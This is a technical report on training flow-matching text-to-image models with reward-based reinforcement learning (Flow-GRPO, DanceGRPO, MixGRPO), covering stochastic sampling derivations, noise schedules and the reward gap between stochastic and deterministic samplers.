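# Mixing deterministic and stochastic sampling steps when flow-matching image models are trained on rewards

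## Flow-matching image models and training on rewards

A text-to-image model is a neural network that turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. In flow matching, a common way to build one, the network learns to turn random noise into an image step by step. Developers first train the model on captioned images. Many then train it again on rewards, which are numerical scores for finished pictures. A reward may measure whether a picture shows the right number of objects, or estimate how much people would like it. This second stage often uses reinforcement learning, which tries random variations and makes those that score well more likely. Reinforcement learning does not suit flow-matching models well, because their usual sampling procedure involves no randomness after the initial noise is drawn.

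### Rectified flow

The image models in question use a form of flow matching called rectified flow, which Liu, Gong and Liu (2022), in *Flow Straight and Fast*, introduced. Take an image x_0 and an array x_1 of Gaussian noise of the same size, and mix them along a straight line:

x_t = (1 − t)·x_0 + t·x_1, with t between 0 and 1.

At t = 0 the sample is the finished image, and at t = 1 it is pure noise. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024), the paper behind Stable Diffusion 3, uses this convention, while Liu, Gong and Liu use the reverse. In practice the "image" is a latent, a compressed array that a separate decoder turns into pixels at the end.

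As t grows, x_t moves along its line at the constant speed x_1 − x_0. Training consists of drawing an image, some noise and a time, giving the network the mixture x_t along with t and the prompt, and penalising the squared difference between its output v(x_t, t) and x_1 − x_0. The network sees only the mixture, though, and many different pairs of image and noise have lines through the same point. The best it can do is the average of their directions:

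v(x, t) = E[x_1 − x_0 | x_t = x].

This output is the velocity. Liu, Gong and Liu prove that a point which starts as noise and follows the exact velocity has, at every t, the same distribution as the mixtures x_t. The distribution at a single time, regardless of the paths leading to it, is called the marginal distribution. The individual paths do change, because straight lines between images and noise may cross but two solutions of a well-behaved differential equation cannot. The learned paths therefore bend where the lines would have met.

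To make a picture, the sampler draws x_1 and solves dx = v dt from t = 1 down to t = 0. The simplest solver is Euler's, which treats the velocity as constant over a short interval Δ:

x_{t−Δ} = x_t − Δ·v(x_t, t).

A toy example shows why a single long step fails. Suppose the data set consists of two one-pixel images with values −1 and +1, equally common. At t = 1 the noise carries no information about the image it is paired with, so the average image is 0 and the velocity is x_1 − 0. A single Euler step from t = 1 to t = 0 therefore lands on 0, which is neither image. With many small steps, the sampler recomputes the velocity at each step, so a path that starts at 0.3 curves away from 0 and ends at +1, while one that starts at −0.3 ends at −1.

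Each step requires a forward pass of the network, and papers count these passes as the number of function evaluations (NFE). *FLUX.1 Kontext* (Batifol, Diagne and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual range as 50 to 250 evaluations per sample. The only random part of this process is the draw of the initial noise x_1, so two runs with the same noise and prompt produce the same image.

### One score for a finished picture

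Pretraining teaches a model to imitate its data, which only loosely matches what users want. In *Integrating Reinforcement Learning with Visual Generative Models*, Liang, Fang and colleagues (2025) list human perception, semantics and physical plausibility among the things that likelihood and reconstruction losses fail to capture. Developers can often define a score for such a property, but the score doesn't always have a usable gradient. For example, the number of giraffes that an object detector finds in a picture jumps from three to four. Policy-gradient methods don't need a gradient through the score, only its value and the probability with which the model made the choices that led to it.

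To train an image model on rewards, researchers treat sampling as a chain of decisions. The state is the prompt c, the time t and the current noisy image x_t. The action is the next, slightly cleaner image x_{t−Δ}, and the policy p_θ(x_{t−Δ} | x_t, c) is the probability that a network with weights θ moves to that image. The reward is zero at every step except the last, when the image is complete. For each prompt, the model generates a group of G images and a reward function scores each one. Training raises the probability of the steps that led to the better images and lowers it for the worse ones. Generating the images, before any weights change, is called the rollout.

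### The GRPO objective

Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, came from work on language models. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, carried it over to flow matching, with T sampling steps per picture, as the maximisation of

J(θ) = E[ (1/G) Σ_i (1/T) Σ_t { min(ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε)·A) − β·D_KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) } ],

where i runs over the pictures in the group and t over the steps. A and ρ belong to picture i, and ρ also depends on the step.

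**Advantage.** A is the picture's reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Older methods such as PPO train a second network to estimate how good a result to expect; GRPO takes the group's own average as the expectation and saves the memory. Say the prompt asks for four giraffes. In *Flow-GRPO* the counting reward is 1 − |N_gen − N_ref| / N_ref, where N_gen is the number of objects found and N_ref the number requested. Four pictures with four, four, three and one giraffes give:

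| Giraffes in the picture | Reward | Reward minus mean (0.75) | Advantage (divided by 0.306) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.00 | +0.25 | +0.82 |
| 4 | 1.00 | +0.25 | +0.82 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.25 | −0.50 | −1.63 |

The picture with three giraffes has exactly the average reward, so it contributes nothing to the reward part of the update. The division also removes the scale of the reward. If a learned scorer had given the same four pictures 22.00, 22.00, 21.99 and 21.97, their advantages would have been the same as before, even though the scores barely differ. If all four rewards are equal, the group provides no reward signal.

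Every sampling step for an image receives that image's advantage, from the early steps that set the rough layout to the last ones that refine texture. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) lists this uniform credit among the method's main weaknesses.

The **policy ratio** ρ is p_θ(x_{t−Δ} | x_t, c) under the current weights divided by the same probability under the weights that generated the picture. Right after a rollout, the two sets of weights are identical, so ρ = 1 everywhere. If training takes several updates from one batch of pictures, the current weights change, and ρ corrects for the pictures having come from a slightly older model.

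**Clipping.** The min and clip stop a single batch from changing a probability too much. Suppose ε = 0.2 and a step from one of the good pictures, with A = +0.82, has a ratio of 1.3. The min selects the clipped product, which uses 1.2 instead of 1.3 and doesn't depend on θ, so the gradient through the reward term is zero. The same happens to a step from the bad picture once its ratio falls below 0.8. But if an update accidentally makes a step from the bad picture more likely, with a ratio of 1.3, the min selects the unclipped product (−2.12 against −1.96). The gradient is then nonzero, so training can lower the step's probability again.

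The last term, the KL penalty, measures how far the current policy has moved from a reference model, normally the pretrained network, frozen for the whole run. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they separate, and β sets its weight. The penalty guards against reward hacking, in which the trained reward rises while image quality, prompt fidelity or diversity falls. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu et al.) sets β to 0.04 for object composition and text rendering and to 0.01 for human preference, with groups of 24 images. At 40 steps per image, a group of 24 takes 960 steps for a single prompt, which is why the paper cuts the rollout to 10 steps in training and keeps 40 for evaluation.

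### Base models and scores

Two open models appear repeatedly in this literature. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium (SD3.5-M) has 2.5 billion parameters, and Stability AI's *Introducing Stable Diffusion 3.5* presents it as a model for consumer hardware. FLUX.1-dev is much larger. Black Forest Labs describe it as a rectified flow transformer with 12 billion parameters, and their example uses 50 steps. They also trained it by guidance distillation. Guidance normally means running the network with and without the prompt and amplifying the difference between the two outputs, and the distilled model imitates the result in a single pass. The published code shows the architecture, but according to *Demystifying Flux Architecture* (2025), Black Forest Labs have not disclosed the data or the training schedule.

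The table lists the six scores used in what follows. Some serve as rewards, some as checks on a model trained for a different reward, and several as both. The right-hand column gives the values that Liu and colleagues report in *Flow-GRPO* for SD3.5-M before any reward training. The ImageReward and UnifiedReward values come from DrawBench, a set of 200 varied prompts, and the others come from the test prompts of each task.

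| Score | What it measures | Where the number comes from | SD3.5-M |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | Right objects, counts, colours and positions | Object detector and colour classifier | 0.63 |
| OCR accuracy | Correct spelling of text in the picture | Edit distance to the requested text | 0.59 |
| HPS-v2.1 | Human preference | Learned from human choices | not reported |
| PickScore | Human preference | Learned from human choices | 21.72 |
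| ImageReward | Human preference | Learned from human rankings | 0.87 |
| UnifiedReward | Human preference | Learned, multimodal reward model | 3.33 |

*GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) uses 553 template prompts in six tasks, such as "a photo of [NUMBER] [OBJECT]s". A detector finds the objects, a second model classifies their colours if the prompt names any, and a picture passes only if everything in the prompt is right. The overall score is the average pass rate over the six tasks. The verdicts matched those of human annotators 83% of the time, compared with 88% agreement between annotators. Objects with holes, overlapping objects of one kind and clip art confuse the detector. For training, Liu and colleagues replace the pass or fail with partial credit, as in the giraffe example. A high GenEval score does not require further training. *RAISE* (2026) reaches 0.94 by refining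 only prompts and pictures at generation time, without changing the model's weights.

The OCR accuracy reward uses optical character recognition, software that reads text in images, to check whether an image contains the requested text. The prompts have the form *A sign that says "…"*, and the reward is max(1 − N_e / N_ref, 0), where N_e is the smallest number of single-character edits that turn the rendered text into the requested text and N_ref is the length of the requested text. For example, the reward is 0.75 if the sign says OPFN instead of OPEN.

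The other four scores come from networks trained on people's judgements of generated images to predict human preference. Each network takes an image and its prompt and returns one number. *Human Preference Score v2* (HPS v2; Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned CLIP, a model that measures how well an image fits a text, on a dataset with 798,090 human choices between images. HPS-v2.1 is a later release of the same scorer, and *HPSv3* (2025) followed it. PickScore was trained on choices made by users of a web application, about 584,000 of them by Wu and colleagues' count. *ImageReward* (2023) used 136,892 compared pairs from annotators who rated each image for alignment with the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness before ranking them. UnifiedReward is a newer and more general model that judges both image understanding and image generation. The scores are on unrelated scales, so only differences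 within one score are meaningful.

The training data give some reason for caution about these predictors. Wu and colleagues found that annotators agreed 93.1% of the time when one picture came from Stable Diffusion 2.0 and the other from the much weaker GLIDE, but only 65.2% of the time between Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0. All the pictures in a GRPO group come from the same model, so comparing them is presumably at the hard end of that range, and the advantage calculation then scales up even small differences in score. The generated pictures in the HPS v2 training set also came from just four models of 2023 or earlier, all of them older than FLUX.1-dev. Batifol and colleagues observe that asking people which picture they prefer tends to favour over-saturated colours, central subjects, strong background blur and a uniform style. A scorer that has learned such choices would probably reward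 the same look. A gain on PickScore or HPS-v2.1 is therefore good evidence that the optimisation worked, but weaker evidence that the pictures improved.

The reward can train the network only through the probability p_θ(x_{t−Δ} | x_t, c). The Euler sampler is deterministic, so a given x_t leads to only one next point and there is no probability that training could use. Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO, both from May 2025, dealt with this by adding noise at every sampling step. MixGRPO and other hybrids add noise at a few steps, leave the rest deterministic and train only the noisy ones. This report examines which steps should be random and how that choice affects the compute needed for training, the gradient the model receives and the images it produces.

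## Why a deterministic sampler gives no policy gradient, and how noise is added

In *Flow-GRPO*, Liu and colleagues give two reasons for replacing the deterministic sampler. First, finding p(x_{t−Δ} | x_t, c) under deterministic dynamics takes a lot of computation because it requires estimating a divergence. Second, and more important in their view, reinforcement learning depends on exploration, while a deterministic sampler has no randomness beyond the starting noise. These reasons describe a real problem imprecisely.

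### Testing the two reasons

Treated as a distribution over next images, an Euler step is a point mass, with all the probability on one image. If an update changes the velocity at x_t, the new model sends x_t to a slightly different image and assigns the old one a probability of zero. The policy ratio is then 0 however small or well chosen the change, so it provides no gradient. *CrystalGRPO* (2026), which applies the same method to predicting crystal structures, likewise states that step probabilities are unavailable for "deterministic Dirac transitions", where Dirac is another name for a point mass.

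The divergence belongs to a different quantity, the density of the finished image. The starting noise has a known Gaussian density, and the flow carries it along, raising it where paths converge and lowering it where they spread. The divergence ∇·v measures how fast neighbouring paths spread as t grows, and along one path

log p_0(x_0) = log p_1(x_1) + ∫_0^1 ∇·v(x_t, t) dt.

In principle, one could treat the whole generation as a single action and use this density in a policy gradient. But the divergence is a sum of derivatives, one for each coordinate of the latent. For a 512-pixel image, the latent of SD3.5-M has 16 × 64 × 64 = 65,536 coordinates, so an exact calculation would need that many derivatives at every point along the path. Random estimates need less computation but are noisy, and training would have to differentiate them again with respect to the weights. The density of an image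 is therefore hard to compute, while a single deterministic step has no density at all, because its starting point fixes its result.

A deterministic sampler still allows some exploration, because different starting noises lead to different pictures. If it made 24 pictures for the prompt about four giraffes, some would probably show three and some four, so the advantages would be well defined. But those advantages would give no policy gradient, because the starting noise comes from N(0, I) whatever the weights are, and its log-probability therefore has zero gradient. Training could not make the starting noises that earned high rewards more common. *Alleviating Sparse Rewards by Modeling Step-Wise and Long-Term Sampling Effects* (2026) notes that with a stochastic sampler, randomness also comes from the steps along the trajectory. The probabilities of those steps depend on the weights.

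Two later methods separate these sources of variation. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (Savani, Kveton and colleagues, 2026) starts every image in a group from the same noise, so all differences in reward come from the stochastic steps. The method learns faster than Flow-GRPO in their tests, but some of the improvement comes from scoring each step separately. *Neighbor GRPO* (2025) instead perturbs the starting noise, keeps the sampler deterministic and replaces the missing step probability with a surrogate based on distances between trajectories. The missing probability is therefore a more basic problem than the lack of exploration, because varying the starting noise can provide exploration but training still needs a substitute for the probability.

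Liu and colleagues support their exploration argument with an experiment in which a low noise level slowed the rise in reward. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of exploration, because the noise level also scales the gradient, as the formula for the step probability will show.

There is also a theoretical argument against training a noiseless sampler. *Adjoint Matching* (Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues, 2024) studies an objective that combines the reward with a KL penalty on whole sampling paths. For a given starting noise, the best solution multiplies each path's original probability by the exponential of its reward, then rescales the results to sum to one. Without noise in the steps, only one path leaves each starting point, so rescaling returns its probability to one and the fine-tuning has no effect.

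### Adding noise without changing the marginals

Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO add Gaussian noise at each Euler step and adjust the drift, the systematic part of the step, so that it removes as much noise as the random part adds. This requires no change to the network. Without the adjustment, each step would still have a probability, but the sample at time t would contain more noise than the mixtures on which the network learned, and the excess would build up from step to step. Another option is to have the network predict a variance along with its velocity, as a text-to-speech system mentioned by Liu and colleagues does, but they object that this requires retraining the pretrained model.

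The derivation starts from how densities change. Let p_t(x) be the marginal density at time t. If points move with the velocity v, the density in a region changes only because points flow in and out:

∂p_t/∂t = −∇·(v p_t).

Now consider a general stochastic differential equation (SDE),

dx = f dt + σ_t dw,

where f is a drift still to be found, σ_t sets the amount of noise, and w is Brownian motion, whose change over an interval Δ is Gaussian with variance Δ. The noise spreads the density out in the way that heat spreads through metal. The Fokker–Planck equation adds a term for this:

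∂p_t/∂t = −∇·(f p_t) + (σ_t²/2) ∇²p_t.

The two processes have the same marginals if they start from the same distribution and the right-hand sides agree. To match them, write the spreading term as a flow. Because ∇p_t = p_t ∇log p_t, it follows that ∇²p_t = ∇·(p_t ∇log p_t), and the condition becomes

∇·(f p_t) − (σ_t²/2) ∇·(p_t ∇log p_t) = ∇·(v p_t).

The drift f = v + (σ_t²/2) ∇log p_t satisfies it, where ∇log p_t is the score, a vector that points towards higher density. Other drifts would also work, since adding a flow that circulates without changing the density still satisfies it, but this one is easy to compute.

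So far t increases, and the process turns images into noise. Sampling runs the other way. A theorem that Anderson published in 1982 gives the reverse of such a process: subtract σ_t² times the score from the drift and keep the noise. That leaves

dx = (v − (σ_t²/2) ∇log p_t) dt + σ_t dw, with t running from 1 down to 0.

Since dt is now negative, the minus sign means each step moves the sample towards higher density. The sampler denoises a little more than the ODE would, which offsets the fresh noise.

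The score is the only unknown left, and the velocity determines it. For a fixed image x_0, the mixture x_t is Gaussian with mean (1 − t)x_0 and variance t² in each coordinate, so the gradient of its log density is −(x_t − (1 − t)x_0)/t² = −x_1/t. Averaging over all the images that could lie behind the same x_t gives the marginal score:

∇log p_t(x) = −E[x_1 | x_t = x]/t.

From the definition of the mixture, x_1 = x_t + (1 − t)(x_1 − x_0). Taking the average of both sides given x_t turns x_1 − x_0 into the velocity, so

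∇log p_t(x) = −(x + (1 − t)·v(x, t))/t.

*Reinforce Adjoint Matching* (2026) states more generally that, given x_t, any two of the velocity, the clean image and the noise determine the third. A network that has learned the velocity therefore needs no extra output for the score.

To simulate the equation, the sampler holds the drift constant over a short interval and draws one Gaussian for the noise. This is the Euler–Maruyama method, the stochastic version of Euler's. With ε drawn from N(0, I), the update is

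x_{t−Δ} = x_t − Δ·{v_θ + (σ_t²/2t)·(x_t + (1 − t)v_θ)} + σ_t√Δ·ε.

Setting σ_t = 0 gives back the deterministic step. Flow-GRPO uses σ_t = a·√(t/(1 − t)), with the noise level a at 0.7.

Implementing this update from the papers requires care with signs. Liu and colleagues write it as a step to t + Δt, so Δt is negative in the drift, but the square root needs its absolute value. Savani and colleagues write the step to t − Δt but print a minus sign in front of the correction, where the derivation gives a plus.

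### A one-dimensional check

Let the "images" be single numbers from N(0, 1), the same distribution as the noise. The mixture at time t then has variance (1 − t)² + t², which is 0.5 at t = 0.5. The mixture at that time contains equal parts of image and noise, so the average difference between them is 0 at every x, and so is the velocity. The score of a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 0.5 is −2x, and the formula gives the same result, −(x + 0.5·0)/0.5 = −2x.

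Take σ = 0.7, which is also what Flow-GRPO's schedule gives at t = 0.5, and a step of Δ = 0.1. The update is

x' = x − 0.1·0.49·x + 0.7·√0.1·ε = 0.951x + 0.221ε.

| Step from t = 0.5 to t = 0.4 | Variance afterwards |
|---|---|
| Deterministic step | 0.500 |
| Contraction alone (0.951x) | 0.452 |
| Noise alone (x + 0.221ε) | 0.549 |
| Full stochastic step | 0.501 |
| Exact marginal at t = 0.4 | 0.520 |

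The contraction removes 0.048 of variance and the noise adds 0.049. These changes cancel to first order in Δ, so halving the step cuts the remainder to about a quarter. Most of the remaining gap to the exact value, 0.520, comes from treating the velocity as 0 for the whole interval, which the deterministic step does too. With the minus sign that Savani and colleagues print, the step would expand x instead of contracting it and give a variance of 0.599, so the sign is presumably a typesetting error.

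The cancellation does not depend on Gaussian data. *PRECISE* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measures denoising progress by the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio (1 − t)²/t². It proves that, to first order, the velocity raises this logarithm by 2Δ/(t(1 − t)), the score correction raises it by a further σ_t²Δ/t², and the fresh noise lowers it by the same amount as the score correction, so all the net progress comes from the velocity. For the step in the table, the three changes are 0.8, 0.196 and −0.196.

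Adding noise changes individual trajectories, but the distribution over many runs stays the same. Two runs from the same x would follow the same path under deterministic sampling, but with noise they separate at the first step, and the final pictures may differ considerably.

### Each step as a Gaussian policy

Given x_t, everything in the update is fixed except ε. The next image therefore follows a Gaussian distribution with mean

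μ_θ = x_t − Δ·{v_θ + (σ_t²/2t)·(x_t + (1 − t)v_θ)}

and variance σ_t²Δ in every coordinate. For a latent with D coordinates, the log-probability of a step is

log p_θ(x_{t−Δ} | x_t, c) = −‖x_{t−Δ} − μ_θ‖² / (2σ_t²Δ) − (D/2)·log(2πσ_t²Δ).

The last term doesn't contain the weights and drops out of the policy ratio:

ρ = exp{ (‖x_{t−Δ} − μ_old‖² − ‖x_{t−Δ} − μ_θ‖²) / (2σ_t²Δ) }.

The ratio rises above 1 if the new mean lies closer to the point that the old model reached. The trainer computes the ratio without calculating any divergence, by storing x_t and x_{t−Δ} during the rollout and running the current network once more at x_t.

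The KL penalty also has a closed form, because two Gaussians with equal variance differ only in their means. The velocity enters the mean with the factor Δ·(1 + σ_t²(1 − t)/(2t)), so

D_KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) = ‖μ_θ − μ_ref‖² / (2σ_t²Δ) = (Δ/2)·(1/σ_t + σ_t(1 − t)/(2t))²·‖v_θ − v_ref‖².

Up to a weight that depends on t, the penalty is the squared difference between the current and the pretrained velocity.

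In the one-dimensional example, suppose a rollout passes through x = 1 at t = 0.5 and draws ε = +1, which takes it to 1.172. An update then changes the velocity at that point from 0 to −0.1. The mean moves from 0.951 to 0.963, closer to 1.172, and the ratio becomes 1.056. If the rollout had drawn ε = −1, the same update would have given a ratio of 0.944. The KL divergence between the new policy and the old is 0.0016 in both cases. In a latent with 65,536 coordinates, the same change in every coordinate would add up to a divergence of about 104, so real updates must change the velocity far less.

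At ρ = 1, right after a rollout, the gradient has a simple form:

∇_θ log p_θ = −(√Δ/σ_t)·(1 + σ_t²(1 − t)/(2t))·(∂v_θ/∂θ)ᵀ ε.

Training multiplies this by the advantage, which gives the policy gradient that the deterministic sampler could not provide. If a picture scored above its group's mean, the update moves the velocity in the direction opposite to the noise ε drawn at that step. Because the sampler subtracts the velocity, its mean step then moves slightly further in the direction of that noise. For a picture that scored below the mean, the update does the reverse.

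The formula also shows why adding a tiny amount of noise does not solve the problem. As σ_t shrinks, the factor √Δ/σ_t grows while the effect of ε on the finished picture fades. Most of the differences in reward then come from the starting noise, which is unrelated to ε, so the gradient estimate is mostly random error. This may partly explain why Liu and colleagues saw slow learning with little noise. The KL penalty for a given change in velocity also grows as 1/σ_t², so the penalty for any change grows without limit as the noise approaches zero. This fits the result of Domingo-Enrich and colleagues that noiseless fine-tuning with a KL penalty has no effect.

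### When the marginals really are the same

Papers often describe the stochastic sampler as equivalent to the deterministic one. Zou and colleagues specify that, for this to hold, the process must run in continuous time and the scores must be exact. The equivalence also requires the velocity to match the marginals it generates, a condition that is easy to overlook because every correctly pretrained model meets it.

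The score is exact only if the velocity is, and Domingo-Enrich and colleagues assume a perfectly trained base model. Real networks make errors in the velocity, and the stochastic step magnifies them because it uses the velocity twice, once directly and once through the score. With Flow-GRPO's schedule, the errors are multiplied by 1 + a²/2 at every t, which is 1.245 for a = 0.7. But the score correction also tends to pull stray samples back towards regions of high density, so the net effect could make the image better or worse.

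Guidance violates the assumption more systematically, because the amplified output is generally no longer the average direction of any set of lines between images and noise. The score formula then gives a vector that is not the score of the guided sampler's marginals. A guided model may therefore produce somewhat different distributions with and without noise, even before any reward training.

The proof that stochastic and deterministic sampling have the same marginals assumes continuous time, but training uses only a few steps. Liu and colleagues compared samples from SD3.5-M by eye and could not distinguish 40-step stochastic images from 40-step deterministic ones. At 10 stochastic steps, the number they use for rollouts, colours drifted and fine details blurred. Savani and colleagues also describe images from the Flow-GRPO sampler as noisy, and say this harms the reward signal because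 reward models were trained on clean images. Liu and colleagues argue that the flaws do little harm, because the advantage compares images made in the same way and so still gives a useful ranking.

Reward training breaks the third condition. During pretraining, the loss trains v(x, t) to match the average direction of the mixtures at every t, so the velocity, the score and the marginals are consistent with one another. The reward depends only on the finished picture, and Sheng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding Sampler Stochasticity in Training Diffusion Models for RLHF* that such an objective does not control the intermediate distributions. After reward training, the sampler still computes its correction from the velocity, but the result may no longer be the score of the distribution that the samples follow. When it is not, contraction and noise no longer cancel, and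 changing σ_t changes the distribution of finished pictures.

In the one-dimensional example, suppose the reward favours larger numbers, and training responds by subtracting a constant c from the velocity at every x and t, which pushes all samples upwards. Solving the equation for the mean exactly shows that the deterministic sampler raises the average finished value by 1.25c, and the stochastic sampler with a = 0.7 raises it by 1.33c. The variance is 1 in both cases. If training has brought the average of the stochastic samples up to 1, a user who samples without noise gets an average of 0.94.

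That loss is avoidable in principle. If the data came from N(μ, 1), the correct velocity would be the original one minus μ·t/(t² + (1 − t)²), which gives an average of exactly μ at every noise level. The constant shift gives that average at only one noise level, and a reward on finished samples generated at that level does not distinguish between the two velocities.

A KL penalty does distinguish between them, but according to Domingo-Enrich and colleagues it selects the right velocity for only one noise schedule. They call this schedule memoryless because it adds so much noise early in sampling that the finished image is independent of the starting noise. With less noise, the penalised objective has a biased optimum. Each starting noise keeps its original share of the probability, so fine-tuning cannot shift probability from starting noises that lead to low-reward images to those that lead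 to better ones. The memoryless schedule removes this bias, and a model fine-tuned with it generates the intended distribution, which is the original distribution reweighted by the exponential of the reward. The fine-tuned model does so under any noise schedule, including one with no noise.

In rectified flow the memoryless schedule is σ_t = √2·√(t/(1 − t)). Zou and colleagues observe that Flow-GRPO's schedule has the same shape with about half the coefficient, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. GRPO's objective also differs from the theorem's because it uses clipping and divides by the group's standard deviation. Doubling the noise is not an obvious fix. *Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching* (2026) warns that with finitely many steps the very large early noise may cause over-exploration and weaken the reward signal.

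### Training with noise, sampling without it

Developers usually want to use the deterministic sampler again after training because it gives cleaner pictures in few steps. Sheng and colleagues define the reward gap as the difference in average reward between stochastic and deterministic samples from the same trained model. In their survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, Liu and colleagues call this work the first formal theory of that gap.

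The theory is only partly reassuring. Sheng and colleagues solve two one-dimensional Gaussian cases for older kinds of diffusion model and find that the gap shrinks to zero as the noising process gets longer. For a process of length T, the gap is at most about 1/(2T) in one case and e^(−T²)/2 in the other. Rectified flow always runs from 0 to 1, so these rates don't carry over directly. For general networks, Sheng and colleagues bound the distance between the two output distributions by a constant times max(η, η²), where η is the noise level and η = 1 is the standard amount in DDPM, the original diffusion sampler. This bound goes to zero as the noise does, but in the proof the constant grows exponentially with how sharply the network's output can change with its input. The constant also depends on the largest noise coefficient. The schedule √(t/(1 − t)) is unbounded at t = 1, so the result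 applies to samplers that use this schedule only if they cap the coefficient.

Sheng and colleagues also state that deterministic samples from the trained model always score at least as well as the base model's, because the trained weights are optimal. But the weights are optimal for the stochastic sampler, which does not by itself guarantee any gain with the deterministic one, so the claim has to be tested by experiment.

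Their first experiments used Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older diffusion model, and DDPO, a policy-gradient method that preceded GRPO for images. They trained it on ImageReward with η = 1.2 and scored both samplers before training and after 200 training steps:

| Prompts | Sampler | ImageReward before | After 200 training steps | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | Deterministic | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.54 |
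| Animals | Stochastic | 0.54 | 1.03 | 0.49 |
| More varied | Deterministic | 0.35 | 1.09 | 0.74 |
| More varied | Stochastic | 0.47 | 1.17 | 0.70 |

The stochastic sampler scores higher throughout, but it also did before training, when the ideal theory predicts no difference. That initial gap must come from finite steps, imperfect score estimates and guidance, which these experiments used at a weight of 5. Measured from each sampler's own starting point, training with noise improved deterministic sampling at least as much as stochastic sampling.

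Training with more noise widened the gap between the stochastic and deterministic samplers, as the bound would suggest. With ImageReward as the reward, the stochastic sampler's lead was 0.08 at η = 1.0, 0.11 at η = 1.2 and 0.14 at η = 1.5. But the deterministic sampler scored highest at η = 1.2, with 0.92, compared with 0.84 at η = 1.0 and 0.77 at η = 1.5. A small gap is therefore not a sufficient goal, since a model that hardly learns could also have one.

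Sheng and colleagues also ran a longer training run with PickScore as the reward, and conclude that the gap between the two samplers narrows as image quality improves. On ImageReward, which was used only as a check, the stochastic sampler's lead fell from 0.160 before training to 0.020 after 1,400 steps. The trend is much weaker on PickScore, where the lead was 0.115 at the start, 0.178 after 800 steps and 0.090 after 1,400. At step 1,476 the reward collapsed, and the gap jumped to 0.907 on PickScore and 0.564 on ImageReward. The two samplers can therefore score very differently once training has damaged the model, and a developer who monitors only the stochastic rollouts would underestimate the damage to deterministic images.

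Sheng and colleagues also tested a flow-matching model, FLUX.1, with MixGRPO. The gap between the deterministic sampler and the one used for training shrank towards zero on both ImageReward and a version of the HPS score, and at η = 1.2 the deterministic sampler consistently scored higher on ImageReward. The two samplers differ less here than in the DDPO comparison, because MixGRPO's rollouts are already deterministic at most steps. The results also come from smoothed training curves rather than a separate set of test prompts.

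The evidence for Flow-GRPO itself is indirect. Liu and colleagues train on 10-step stochastic rollouts and evaluate with 40 steps, and SD3.5-M still improves from 0.63 to 0.95 on GenEval. Their pictures of training progress come from a 40-step deterministic sampler and improve along with the reward. The gains therefore survive a large change of sampler, but these results give little indication of how much reward is lost in the change. The measurements by Sheng and colleagues don't settle this either, because they start at η = 1. That corresponds to a = √2 on the scale of rectified flow, about twice the noise that Flow-GRPO uses. If their bound is a guide, the gap should be smaller at a = 0.7, although the lower noise also takes training further from the one schedule for which theory predicts no gap.

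## How much noise to add, and the errors of finite steps

In continuous time and with exact scores, the marginals are the same for every σ_t, so the derivation sets no limit on the amount of noise. In practice the noise has to be limited because training rollouts often take only about ten steps. With steps that long, more noise makes the images in a group more varied, but it also moves each sample further from the mixtures of image and noise the network was trained on.

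### Two noise schedules

Flow-GRPO sets the noise level to σ_t = a·√(t/(1 − t)) with a = 0.7, while DanceGRPO uses one constant for all steps, 0.3 by default. *Flow-Factory* (Ping, Jia and colleagues, 2026) implements both in one code base, with a single setting to switch between them. Flow-GRPO's noise is strongest at the start of sampling, when the layout forms, and fades towards the end. The formula is infinite at t = 1, where sampling begins, so the code has to substitute a finite number for the first step.

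Zou and colleagues compare schedules by how much the score correction can magnify the network's errors. They divide the denoising progress due to the correction by that due to the velocity, using the measure from the previous section, and get σ_t²(1 − t)/(2t).

| Schedule | σ_t at t = 0.9 | σ_t at t = 0.5 | σ_t at t = 0.1 | Ratio at t = 0.9 | Ratio at t = 0.5 | Ratio at t = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
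| Flow-GRPO, a = 0.7 | 2.10 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.245 | 0.245 | 0.245 |
| DanceGRPO, 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.005 | 0.045 | 0.405 |
| Memoryless, a = √2 | 4.24 | 1.41 | 0.47 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Flow-GRPO's schedule keeps the ratio at a²/2 throughout. Zou and colleagues recommend a constant ratio like this and consider DanceGRPO's constant noise too weak early and too strong late. In their tests, constant noise produced little variation in layout and damaged fine detail, and a run with 30 sampling steps became unstable after 600 of its 1,000 training iterations. Their argument makes the constant ratio a sensible default but doesn't prove it optimal, because the network's errors may do more harm at some times than at others.

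### How much noise training needs

Liu and colleagues varied the noise level a on the text-rendering task, with OCR accuracy as the reward. At a = 0.1 the reward rose slowly. Raising a to 0.7 sped up learning, but raising it further to 1.0 brought no more benefit. Much higher noise degraded the images until the reward was zero and training failed.

Flow-GRPO explains the plateau by saying that exploration is already sufficient at a noise level *a* of 0.7. The failure at high noise may also come from the Euler–Maruyama step, which becomes less accurate as *a* grows. Zou and colleagues trained on PickScore with a more accurate step and found stable performance at 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 on the same scale, with some decline at 0.5 and 2.5. The reward and several other settings differ between the two experiments, but the results suggest that part of the upper limit on noise in Flow-GRPO comes from its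 sampler.

### Where the memoryless schedule gets its √2

The previous section introduced the memoryless schedule of Domingo-Enrich and colleagues, which has Flow-GRPO's shape with a = √2. The constant follows from running the process in the other direction. Take a fixed image x_0 and turn it gradually into noise with

dx = −x/(1 − t) dt + σ_t dw, with t running from 0 to 1.

The drift shrinks the image's share to 1 − t, as in the mixtures used for pretraining. The variance s² of the noise changes at the rate −2s²/(1 − t) + σ_t². To match the mixtures it has to equal t² at every time, so

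2t = −2t²/(1 − t) + σ_t², which gives σ_t² = 2t/(1 − t).

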